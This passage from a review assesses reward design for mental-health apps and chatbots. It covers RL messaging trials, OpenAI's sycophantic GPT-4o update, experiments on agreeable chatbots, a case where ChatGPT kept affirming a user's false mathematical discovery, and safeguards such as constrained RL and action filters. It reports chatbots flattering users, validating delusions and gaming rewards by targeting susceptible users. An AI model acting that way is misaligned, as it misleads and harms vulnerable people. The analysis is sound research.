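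However, the test may have been too strict. The published standard errors almost exactly match what you get by treating the step counts before and during the trial as if they came from different people. Someone who walks a lot in one month usually walks a lot in the next, and accounting for this makes a change easier to detect. If the correlation between the months were 0.5, the standard error for the 147 steps would fall from 83 to about 59, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. On the other hand, the algorithm learned from everyone in its arm together, so their results are not fully independent, which could make the true standard errors larger. Only 7,711 people (57%) had usable data, and those who dropped out may have responded differently.

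Lee and colleagues attribute the fading effect partly to the reward, which covered only the next 24 hours and so did not train the algorithm to keep people interested in the nudges over the following weeks. The designers of HeartSteps and Oralytics tried to account for this habituation in their algorithms.

PEARL's exit survey also gives reason for caution about using approval as a reward. Among respondents in the no-nudge arm, 49% said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, even though they had never received one.

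### Does a measured behaviour make a better reward?

| Trial | Reward | Comparison | People analysed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StayWell | Mood rating from 1 to 9 | Random tips; mood question only | 949 | Depression fell 0.6 points more than with random tips and 0.5 more than with the question alone; not significant |
| Pain therapy | Steps and interference from pain | Ten 45-minute therapist calls | 278 randomised | Disability 0.7 points lower at three months; no worse than ordinary therapy, with less than half the therapist time |
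| DIAMANTE | Steps over the coming day | Random messages; weekly mood question | 168 | 606 more daily steps by week 24, against 59 and 136; significant, but from a lower start |
| REINFORCE | Share of doses taken | No motivational texts | 60 | Adherence 13.6 points higher after adjustment, 6.6 before |
| PEARL | Change in steps over 24 hours | Random nudges; survey-based nudges; none | 7,711 | 147 more daily steps than with random nudges in month two; not significant as published |

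At first sight, the trials that rewarded a measured behaviour did better than the one that rewarded mood. There is good reason to expect this, because depression can distort a mood rating but not a pedometer reading. A message about walking can also change how much someone walks in the next few hours, whereas a tip about helpful thinking may take weeks to have any effect.

But DIAMANTE, REINFORCE and PEARL also had an easier target, because the main outcome in each was almost the same quantity as the reward. If an algorithm trained on steps increases steps, the optimisation has worked, but the patients may not be healthier. DIAMANTE recruited people for their diabetes and depression, yet its main paper reports neither blood sugar nor depression at the end. REINFORCE's paper reports adherence but not blood sugar. To succeed, StayWell had to raise mood ratings, and the higher ratings had to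 translate into fewer symptoms. Only the pain trial passed a test of that kind, and its design cannot show that the algorithm was responsible.

Only three of the five trials compared the algorithm's choice of messages with random messages, the comparison that isolates the algorithm's effect. StayWell found no significant difference. DIAMANTE found a significant difference, but its groups differed at the start, which puts the result in doubt. PEARL found a small difference in the first month and a smaller, uncertain one in the second.

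Even those three differ in too many ways to attribute their results to the reward. StayWell learned from each person separately, while PEARL pooled data from thousands of people. The facts that most influenced PEARL's algorithm were fixed, such as weight, age and usual step count, and a separate model for each person cannot use them. StayWell might have done better with the same mood rating if it had pooled its data. A fair test would give two groups the same app and algorithm, reward mood in one group and a behaviour such as time spent outside the home in the other, and measure symptoms in both. With effects this small, it would need many hundreds of people in each group.

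### How the trials looked for harm

Of the four messaging trials, only StayWell has a section on adverse events in its main paper. Its software searched participants' replies for words such as "kill", "die" and "hurt" and emailed the research team when it found one. The team reviewed each alert within 24 hours. Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false, because the software matched letters inside other words, for example "kill" in "skills" and "die" in "San Diego".

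The remaining alert was serious. A tip had suggested that the participant think of a time when they had managed to improve their mood, and they answered that maybe they could just die. The lead researcher wrote to check on the participant, who confirmed that they were safe. The team sent crisis line numbers, and the participant finished the study.

This system could detect distress only in people who texted one of the listed words. Someone who answered 1 every evening or stopped answering would not have triggered an alert. The exit survey would not have identified suicidal thoughts either, because it used the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that omits the question about them. The trial also excluded from its analysis the 54 people who texted "stop", which they did after an average of 17 days. Some of them may have left because the messages made them feel worse.

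The papers on DIAMANTE, REINFORCE and PEARL have no such section. Harm from a reminder to walk is probably rare, but possible in these groups. Taking glucose-lowering drugs more reliably can cause low blood sugar in some patients, and REINFORCE included people who also used insulin. The pain trial had a data monitoring committee, according to its registry entry as copied in trials.co's *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*. The trial also measured depression as a secondary outcome and found no significant difference between the groups.

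Even with perfect records, a trial can miss rare harm. If an app seriously harms 0.8% of its users, a trial with 378 people in the adaptive arm has a 5% chance of seeing no cases. REINFORCE, with 29 patients in that arm, would have about the same chance of missing a harm that affects 10%.

An average can hide harm to a small share of users. Suppose that 2% of StayWell's users were susceptible, like the gameable users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, and that the algorithm raised their depression scores by five points each. That would be about six of the 313 people in the adaptive arm who completed the exit survey. The arm's average would rise by only 0.1 points, far less than the margin of error. Reporting how many people in each arm got substantially worse would make this harm easier to see, though six cases could still be mistaken for chance.

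Dependence is even harder to detect because it can look like success. A person who answers every message and completes every week counts as engaged, whether the programme is helping them manage alone or they cannot do without it. None of the five trials measured reliance as a main outcome.

Most of these trials also stopped measuring outcomes when the messages stopped. StayWell sent its exit survey on day 61, and DIAMANTE, REINFORCE and PEARL followed people only while the programme was running. The pain trial is the exception. Its therapy lasted ten weeks, and it measured disability again at six months, when its patients were still doing at least as well as those who had received ordinary therapy. For an app that people might use for years, researchers could switch off the messages for a randomly chosen half of users and compare the two halves' symptoms a month or two later.

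## Evidence from people using chatbots trained for approval

The messaging apps in those trials could send only what their designers allowed. A chatbot generates its own replies, so a change in its reward can affect every conversation. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that the model had become too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT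 each week.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Pan and colleagues call this kind of error misweighting.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user wants to quit their job after one bad day. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply earns 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply earns more once *w* exceeds one third. If *w* starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.2, the frank reply still earns more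 after either change alone, but the flattering one earns more after both.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal also used. A model trained to win approval will tend to pass such a test whether or not it is good for people. RLVER's benchmark had a similar weakness.

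OpenAI's account is the best evidence that a reward made a released chatbot more sycophantic, but it is the company's own diagnosis. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not describe a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people were harmed.

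OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it would not help someone whom the chatbot has persuaded over several months that they are better off alone, because that person may be entirely satisfied.

### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and measured how such replies affect people's judgement.

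The researchers first checked how often 11 widely used models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also presented 6,560 statements about deceiving people, breaking the law and other harmful acts. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took an explicit position. But the typical model took a position on only about 1,430 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of all the statements.

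Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower scores were with the supportive version, on scales from 1 to 7.

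| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

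Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received disapproving ones. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. Many described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair.

The preference for support was modest. The published interval for the live chats implies a difference in rated quality of about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen supportive conversation would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen disapproving one about 59% of the time. Few people would notice a difference this small, but RL can exploit it over millions of ratings.

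Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulations that some users reward harmful replies. This study partly supports that assumption, since ordinary people gave somewhat higher ratings to a chatbot that wrongly took their side. However, the researchers kept the risk to participants low, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how someone would respond in the middle of a craving or a delusion. The study also measured the "dependence" in its title as participants' stated intention, after a single conversation, to use the chatbot again.

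A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than support making them less willing. Some later evidence suggests this. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results can both be right. But if criticism accounts for much of the difference, a developer who only removes the flattery will gain less than the table suggests.

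### Advice that people follow without feeling better

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, a year older than the update that OpenAI withdrew. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. The researchers contacted people again two to three weeks later, because people may not do what they intend to do right after a chat.

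Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, where the model also offered suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. In half of the conversations about personal problems, the chatbot had the person's questionnaire answers and other details, which raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People do seem to evaluate the advice, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants adopted an AI's moral advice less often when its justifications were poor.

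The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety and other aspects of wellbeing into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. In every group, about 6 to 8% of people had become noticeably more depressed or anxious. There was no sign that the type of conversation affected this.

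A developer who rewarded a chatbot whenever users followed its advice would have recorded a success in three quarters of these conversations, even though the advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Rewarding users' mood at the end of a session could be worse, because the hobby conversations left people feeling better. A chatbot trained on that reward might learn to change the subject when someone raised a problem.

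The study can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to a chatbot. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes to please the researchers. The study's reassuring safety findings come from a single session with a general population, during which a second model checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Telling GPT-4o to be careful made no detectable difference to how often it produced such messages.

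### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no conversations. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. The neutral chatbot also needed a second pass to remove any validating language that the model had added unprompted.

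By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on average compared with 5.70, though they didn't spend less time with others. The researchers think that being understood so easily by a chatbot made people judge their friends by a higher standard. People in the neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

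The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on three of the study's four main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. It also did not change their general mood relative to the other chatbots. The conversation topics all involved a doubtful decision, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the study may overstate the effect of everyday use. On the other hand, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, whereas a commercial assistant with memory might seem more understanding each week.

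In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone they were close to. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. This may hardly matter for most people, but it could matter more for people with social anxiety, who already overestimate how badly a conversation will go and may take the feeling that there is nothing left to discuss as a reason not to call a friend. However, the study did not recruit people with anxiety disorders, and its effects were no larger among those with weaker social ties.

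Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward based on which chatbot people choose would therefore favour sycophancy, even though users had tried the alternatives.

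In these experiments, researchers changed how a chatbot replied and measured the effect on people. None of them compared chatbots trained with different rewards. The results show that agreeable replies have these effects and that people somewhat prefer them, but evidence that RL produces such replies must come from other sources, such as the GPT-4o update and the simulations.

### Therabot: a chatbot trained on therapists' examples

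Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019, learned from examples of good replies rather than from its users' approval. Its lead developer, the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the team took two existing open models, Falcon and Llama 2, and trained them further on dialogues that experts had prepared. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, without any score for users' reactions. The Llama 2 model may already have had some approval training, because Meta released versions with and without RL on human preferences, and Jacobson does not specify which one the team used.

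Therabot is meant to explain exposure to socially anxious users and guide them from easier situations to harder ones. It can do this because therapists do it in its training examples. An app that maximised the user's mood that night would never do it, as the earlier calculations showed.

The trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), 106 of them could use the chatbot as much as they liked for four weeks, and the other 104 had no access. Among the users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

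Some of that improvement would have happened anyway. Depression scores fell by about a quarter even in StayWell's control arm. Jacobson nevertheless describes the effects as about as large as those of the best standard treatments. The comparison group was a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*), which controls for natural recovery but not for the encouragement of having something new to try or someone to talk to.

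The trial also tested the chatbot together with its supervisors. Staff read every message in close to real time and contacted participants to correct anything inappropriate Therabot said, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research. Jacobson expects later trials to rely more on automated checks. In August, Valley News (2026) reported that Therabot was still available only in approved studies, although other apps marketed as AI therapists were open to anyone.

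The Therabot trial is good evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms without being trained for users' approval. No group used a version trained that way, so the trial cannot show that approval training would have worsened the results.

It also makes emotional attachment harder to interpret. Participants formed a strong bond with the chatbot, and Jacobson believes they could not have benefited without one. He wants to avoid the kind of attachment people form to AI companions. If a user declares love for Therabot, it is supposed to ask about the feeling instead of returning it. He also thinks therapy is too tiring to encourage overuse, and his team saw no sign of problematic use in the trial. A high closeness score could therefore come from successful therapy or from unhealthy dependence, and a reward based on that score would reinforce both equally.

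### Working backwards from conversations

Companies rarely disclose the rewards they use to train popular chatbots. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to learn about the rewards behind three chatbots from about 47,000 conversational turns. They examined OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two companion services, Replika and Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked to it weekly for four weeks. Replika and Character.AI users donated theirs.

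A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress about oneself or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The researchers then applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The method assumes that the probability of a reply grows exponentially with its value to the system. If a chatbot answered distress with advice 60% of the time and with a question 20% of the time, the method would infer that advice earns ln(60/20) ≈ 1.1 more reward than a question, ignoring any effect on later turns.

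When users were distressed about themselves, GPT-4.1 gave advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30 percentage points). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its data mixed 112 characters. These differences may partly reflect who took part and how the researchers obtained the conversations.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its rate of follow-up questions to users in this kind of distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere, but seldom challenged what they said. In an exploratory comparison, its rate of follow-up questions when people described distress caused by outside events was 27 points lower for those with more depression, anxiety and loneliness.

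Chu and colleagues see this as a gradual withdrawal from people who need attention. But this version of GPT-4.1 retained information from earlier sessions, so it may simply have needed fewer questions by the fourth week. Fewer questions also aren't clearly worse for everyone, since a person with OCD who keeps returning for reassurance may be better off with a limit. The study didn't track whether users' symptoms improved or worsened, so its results can't show which view is right. The language model that labelled the replies also missed about two thirds of those that human annotators classed as challenges, limits or referrals, so the chatbots probably gave more of them than the results suggest.

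The researchers stress that the inferred reward is not necessarily the one used in training. In the example above, the method would infer the same 1.1 for a chatbot that had never undergone RL and picked its replies at random with those probabilities. A company's hidden instructions or safety filters could also produce the pattern. Even if a chatbot did learn from a reward, many different rewards would explain its behaviour equally well. For example, the added term for changes in a health score, described earlier, does not change the best policy, so no number of conversations could reveal whether a company's reward included one.

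The method also predicted replies in new conversations about as well as simple counts of which reply followed which kind of message. The study is best read as a description of what the chatbots did rather than why they did it. Replika might ask a lonely person many questions because it was rewarded for engagement, rewarded for empathy or instructed to be curious.

### Reliance figures and a case of delusion

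Chatbot companies have data on far more users than any study covers. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Out of roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

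Percentages this small depend heavily on how accurate the detection is. If the company's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand as attached, two thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The method could also miss people who rely on ChatGPT heavily without saying so. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused these problems. Many people with psychosis would be among 800 million users of any product, and someone who was already isolated may turn to a chatbot for company.

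Users' own accounts give a better idea of how reliance develops. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One person with anxiety described asking ChatGPT for statistics about illnesses, which tended to make them spiral. ChatGPT supplied the numbers without question and sometimes offered more. This closely resembles the way relatives accommodate OCD. But the researchers also found people coping with trauma or isolation who sought out affirming replies and felt helped by them. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so this figure does not estimate how many users are addicted.

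The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, is unusually well documented because he gave his entire conversation with ChatGPT to the *New York Times*, where Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported on it in August 2025. Over three weeks in May 2025, Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with world-changing uses. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept replying that the discovery was real. He began to let go of the belief only after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true.

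OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update before these conversations began, so the earlier version, which OpenAI considered more balanced, could evidently sustain a delusion too. The reporters also gave parts of the conversation to Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to continue. Both replied much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had been sceptical when Brooks approached it in a new conversation. The weeks of conversation history may therefore have mattered as much as any one company's training. A single case isn't enough to separate the two influences or to estimate how often such spirals happen.

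## Tests of safeguards, and the rules for systems that keep adapting

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o only after it had reached a huge number of users. Researchers have proposed safeguards that would act earlier, while a system is learning or choosing its next message. Most of these proposals exist only as a formula or a small simulation, so working through the arithmetic is often the best available test.

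### A limit on harm alongside the reward

Constrained RL maximizes a reward while keeping a separately measured quantity, such as distress, below a limit. Keerthana and Gupta apply it to behavioural health in a framework they call Responsible RL. They point out that most earlier work on safe RL concerned physical dangers, such as robot collisions.

At each step *t*, the system receives a reward R and incurs a cost C. Its task is to

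maximise E[Σ γᵗR] while keeping E[Σ γᵗC] ≤ d,

where E is the average over everything that might happen and d is the limit. The system chooses actions based on a state with three parts. One contains stable facts about the person, such as a diagnosis, and another their history with the app. The third is an estimate of their emotions from their wording, tone of voice or own reports. The reward is a weighted sum,

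R = w₁ × engagement + w₂ × emotional fit − w₃ × [safety violation],

where the bracket is 1 if the action breaks a safety rule and 0 if not.

The last term is a fixed penalty like TherapyGym's, so a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh it. The limit d is there to prevent this. During training, the system maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and the multiplier λ changes after every round:

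new λ = old λ + η(Ĉ − d).

Here Ĉ is the cost measured in that round, η sets the size of the adjustment, and λ cannot fall below zero.

Suppose a manipulative message earns 0.5 more reward than an honest one and has a cost of 1. The app sends it to 5% of users, so the average cost is 0.05, above the limit of 0.02. With η at 10 and the multiplier λ starting at 0, λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.3 per round. After two rounds λ is 0.6, and the manipulative message scores lower than the honest one. A fixed penalty of 0.3 would not have been enough. The multiplier grows for as long as the system exceeds its cost limit, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so designers do not have to guess the right penalty.

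But λ also falls when the cost is below the limit. Once the app stops sending the manipulative message, the cost drops to 0 and λ falls to 0.4, where the reward from manipulation again exceeds the penalty. A system that gains from harm will therefore tend to cause as much of it as the limit allows. The multiplier also responds only to harm that has already happened. That is acceptable in a simulator, but an app that learns from its own patients would have to hurt some of them before the penalty grew.

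Keerthana and Gupta have not tested their framework, but they outline a simulation that would compare it with fixed rules, RL rewarded for engagement alone, and RL with a simple emotional penalty.

The choice of cost could also cause problems. In the proposed simulation, an action that doesn't match the user's emotional state raises the cost. "Staying in tonight is fine" probably matches an anxious person's emotions much better than an invitation to a party, so a strictly enforced limit could lead the app to suggest less exposure. Designers could set the limit, d, high enough to allow for the distress of a full course of exposure, but the app could then use that allowance on distress that doesn't help the patient.

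### What an average limit allows

The limit in Responsible RL applies to the *average* cost. Suppose each person's cost runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means serious harm such as a relapse, and the limit is 0.02. A policy that seriously harms 20 people in 1,000 and leaves the other 980 unharmed has an average cost of 20/1,000 = 0.02, so it meets the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) warns that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. Something similar could happen in therapy, since the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies.

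Averaging over time has the same weakness. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* limits the average safety penalty across all decisions in a simulated 96-hour treatment, which means many safe hours can offset one very dangerous hour.

Lowering the limit on average cost gives more protection against serious harm. Because costs cannot be negative, the share of people with a cost of 1 can never exceed the average cost. A limit of 0.0001 would therefore guarantee that the policy seriously harms at most one person in 10,000. But it would also rule out an exposure exercise that causes everyone passing discomfort with a cost of 0.01.

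Limits of other kinds can tell these cases apart. The table compares three invented policies, each with an average cost of 0.02.

| Policy | Highest expected cost for any one person | Average cost among the worst-off 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harms 20 recognisable people in 1,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gives everyone a 2% chance of serious harm | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Mildly distresses everyone | 0.02 | 0.02 |

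A limit of 0.02 on each person's expected cost would reject the policy that singles out 20 people but accept the one that gives everyone a 2% chance of serious harm, even though both harm about 20 people in 1,000. Per-person limits therefore protect people from being targeted but do not make harm rarer.

Safety limits that apply in each state are also harder to enforce. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single multiplier pools the risk across all states and cannot guarantee safety in any particular one. Recent methods use a neural network to set a different multiplier for each state. An app could then be stricter with a new user who resembles people it has harmed before. However, because the network generalises between states, it amplifies the swings in training that multipliers already cause.

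Designers could instead limit the average harm score among the worst-off, a measure financial analysts call conditional value at risk. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests this for rare but severe side effects of treatment. In a group of 1,000 people, the worst-off 5% are 50 people. If 20 of them have a score of 1 and the other 30 have 0, the average is 0.4. A limit of 0.1 would rule out both policies that cause serious harm and allow the one that causes mild distress. It would still allow serious harm to five people in 1,000.

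Looking only at the worst-off 1% would be stricter, but in a trial arm of 300 people that means three patients, whose results could be mostly chance. *BCPPO* (2026) deals with scarce data by training several predictors of cost on different samples and adding a penalty where they disagree. A therapy app built this way would be more cautious with patients unlike those in its training data.

Developers of language models face the same choice. Safe RLHF trains one model on people's judgements of which replies are helpful and another on their judgements of which are harmful. It then trains the chatbot to be more helpful while limiting its average harmfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the chatbot meets the limit. For example, to be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is at most 2%,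 developers would have to find no more than 12 cases in 1,000 test conversations. This protects against a lucky sample, but developers could still miss a small group whom the chatbot harms almost every time.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares how often a new model and a reference model cause harm across the whole range of severity. Ideally, the new model would exceed any given level of harm no more often than the reference model does. A developer could use this comparison to detect a chatbot that had replaced many small harms with a few severe ones. But the comparison would not reveal that harm had moved from one group of users to another if the number of harms at each level stayed the same.

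All of these methods also assume that the cost measures harm correctly, but a cost can be misspecified just as a reward can. Someone judging replies one at a time would probably not mark "staying in tonight is fine" as harmful, and a cost model trained on such judgements would let the app send it every night.

### Filtering out forbidden actions

A penalty makes a harmful action less likely but rarely impossible. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional-support chatbot trained with a reward for using a safe strategy with a high-risk user and a penalty for anything else. If a system chooses between a safe and an unsafe reply with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value, and the safe reply is worth 5 points more, it will still choose the unsafe one about once in 150 times, a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵).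 After training, the chatbot's policy favoured safety in 90.8% of high-risk samples, and the researchers do not claim a worst-case guarantee.

The alternative is to remove forbidden actions before the system compares rewards. *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes this for digital therapeutics, which are apps that deliver treatment. One part of the system predicts how the patient will respond to each possible exercise and estimates how certain that prediction is. Another part removes every exercise that breaks a rule written by medical experts, then picks the best of the rest. A rule might forbid intense exercises when a patient is very tired or distressed, for example. If the predictions are too uncertain, the app uses the lowest-risk standard treatment and alerts a clinician.

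In this design, the system cannot take a forbidden action, however high the reward, and clinicians can read the rules without understanding the prediction model. But the system can still exploit whatever the rules allow. Rim's reward is engagement, defined as whether the patient completes the day's exercise, so the app could learn to offer the easiest exercise the rules permit. A rule against demanding exercises for distressed patients might also prevent a socially anxious person from ever receiving exposure.

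Rim, of Rowan Corporation in Seoul, tested the design on 100 virtual patients with depression over 56 days. Interventions that were too frequent or too intense could make a patient's mood drop sharply. Rim compared the design with a fixed schedule and a "greedy" policy, which had no safety rules and always chose whatever had given the best long-term result in the past.

| Strategy | Exercises completed | Completion rate | Exercises offered, as implied by the rate | Unsafe days |
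|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE_DTx | 1,146 | 88.8% | About 1,290 | 0% |
| Greedy | 2,098 | 41.1% | About 5,100 | 51.7% |
| Fixed schedule | 2,034 | 72.6% | About 2,800 | 21.9% |

Rim writes that SAFE_DTx achieved the greatest total engagement, but its patients completed the fewest exercises. If the completion rate is the share of offered exercises that patients completed, SAFE_DTx offered each patient about 13 exercises in 56 days, compared with 28 on the fixed schedule and 51 under the greedy policy. Much of its safety may therefore have come from offering fewer exercises. A fixed schedule with an exercise every fourth day might have been just as safe, but the simulation did not include one. Rim also describes the fixed schedule as safe, although more than a fifth of its patient-days were unsafe.

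The absence of unsafe days mainly shows that the software enforced its rules. Rim designed the virtual patients, the rules and the definition of an unsafe day, so he could anticipate the dangers in a way that might not be possible with real patients. He calls the simulation illustrative rather than evidence of clinical benefit, and he did not compare the design with other constrained RL methods. He recommends testing the design next on past records, then with clinicians reviewing each recommendation, and finally in a randomised trial.

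A chatbot's replies are harder to filter because they vary too much for anyone to list all the forbidden ones. Another model has to check each reply, and it may let borderline cases through, as the filter did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Limits and filters leave the reward unchanged. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to change it in at least one widely available mode, which users could switch on when they wanted help with their lives. Developers would train and evaluate this mode for long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acted as a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

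One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Rating each reply separately will not penalise this pattern. It is a milder form of the problem with reassurance in OCD.

They suggest three training signals that could capture the delayed effect. The cheapest, a rubric reward, scores each reply for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict how people fare. A more expensive option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, then reward each reply that improves the predicted outcome, though the chatbot might learn to exploit the model's errors.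 The most expensive is to follow people up, compare whole conversations and favour those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Long delays make it hard to tell which replies affected the outcome. Someone who receives 20 replies a day will have read 600 by the end of a month, when a questionnaire produces a single score, whereas a thumbs-up comes with the reply it rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 5 points and that a system's habit of reassuring people lowers them by 0.5. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large companies have enough users for such a study, but only some users would agree to take part, and those who were doing badly might not answer the questionnaire.

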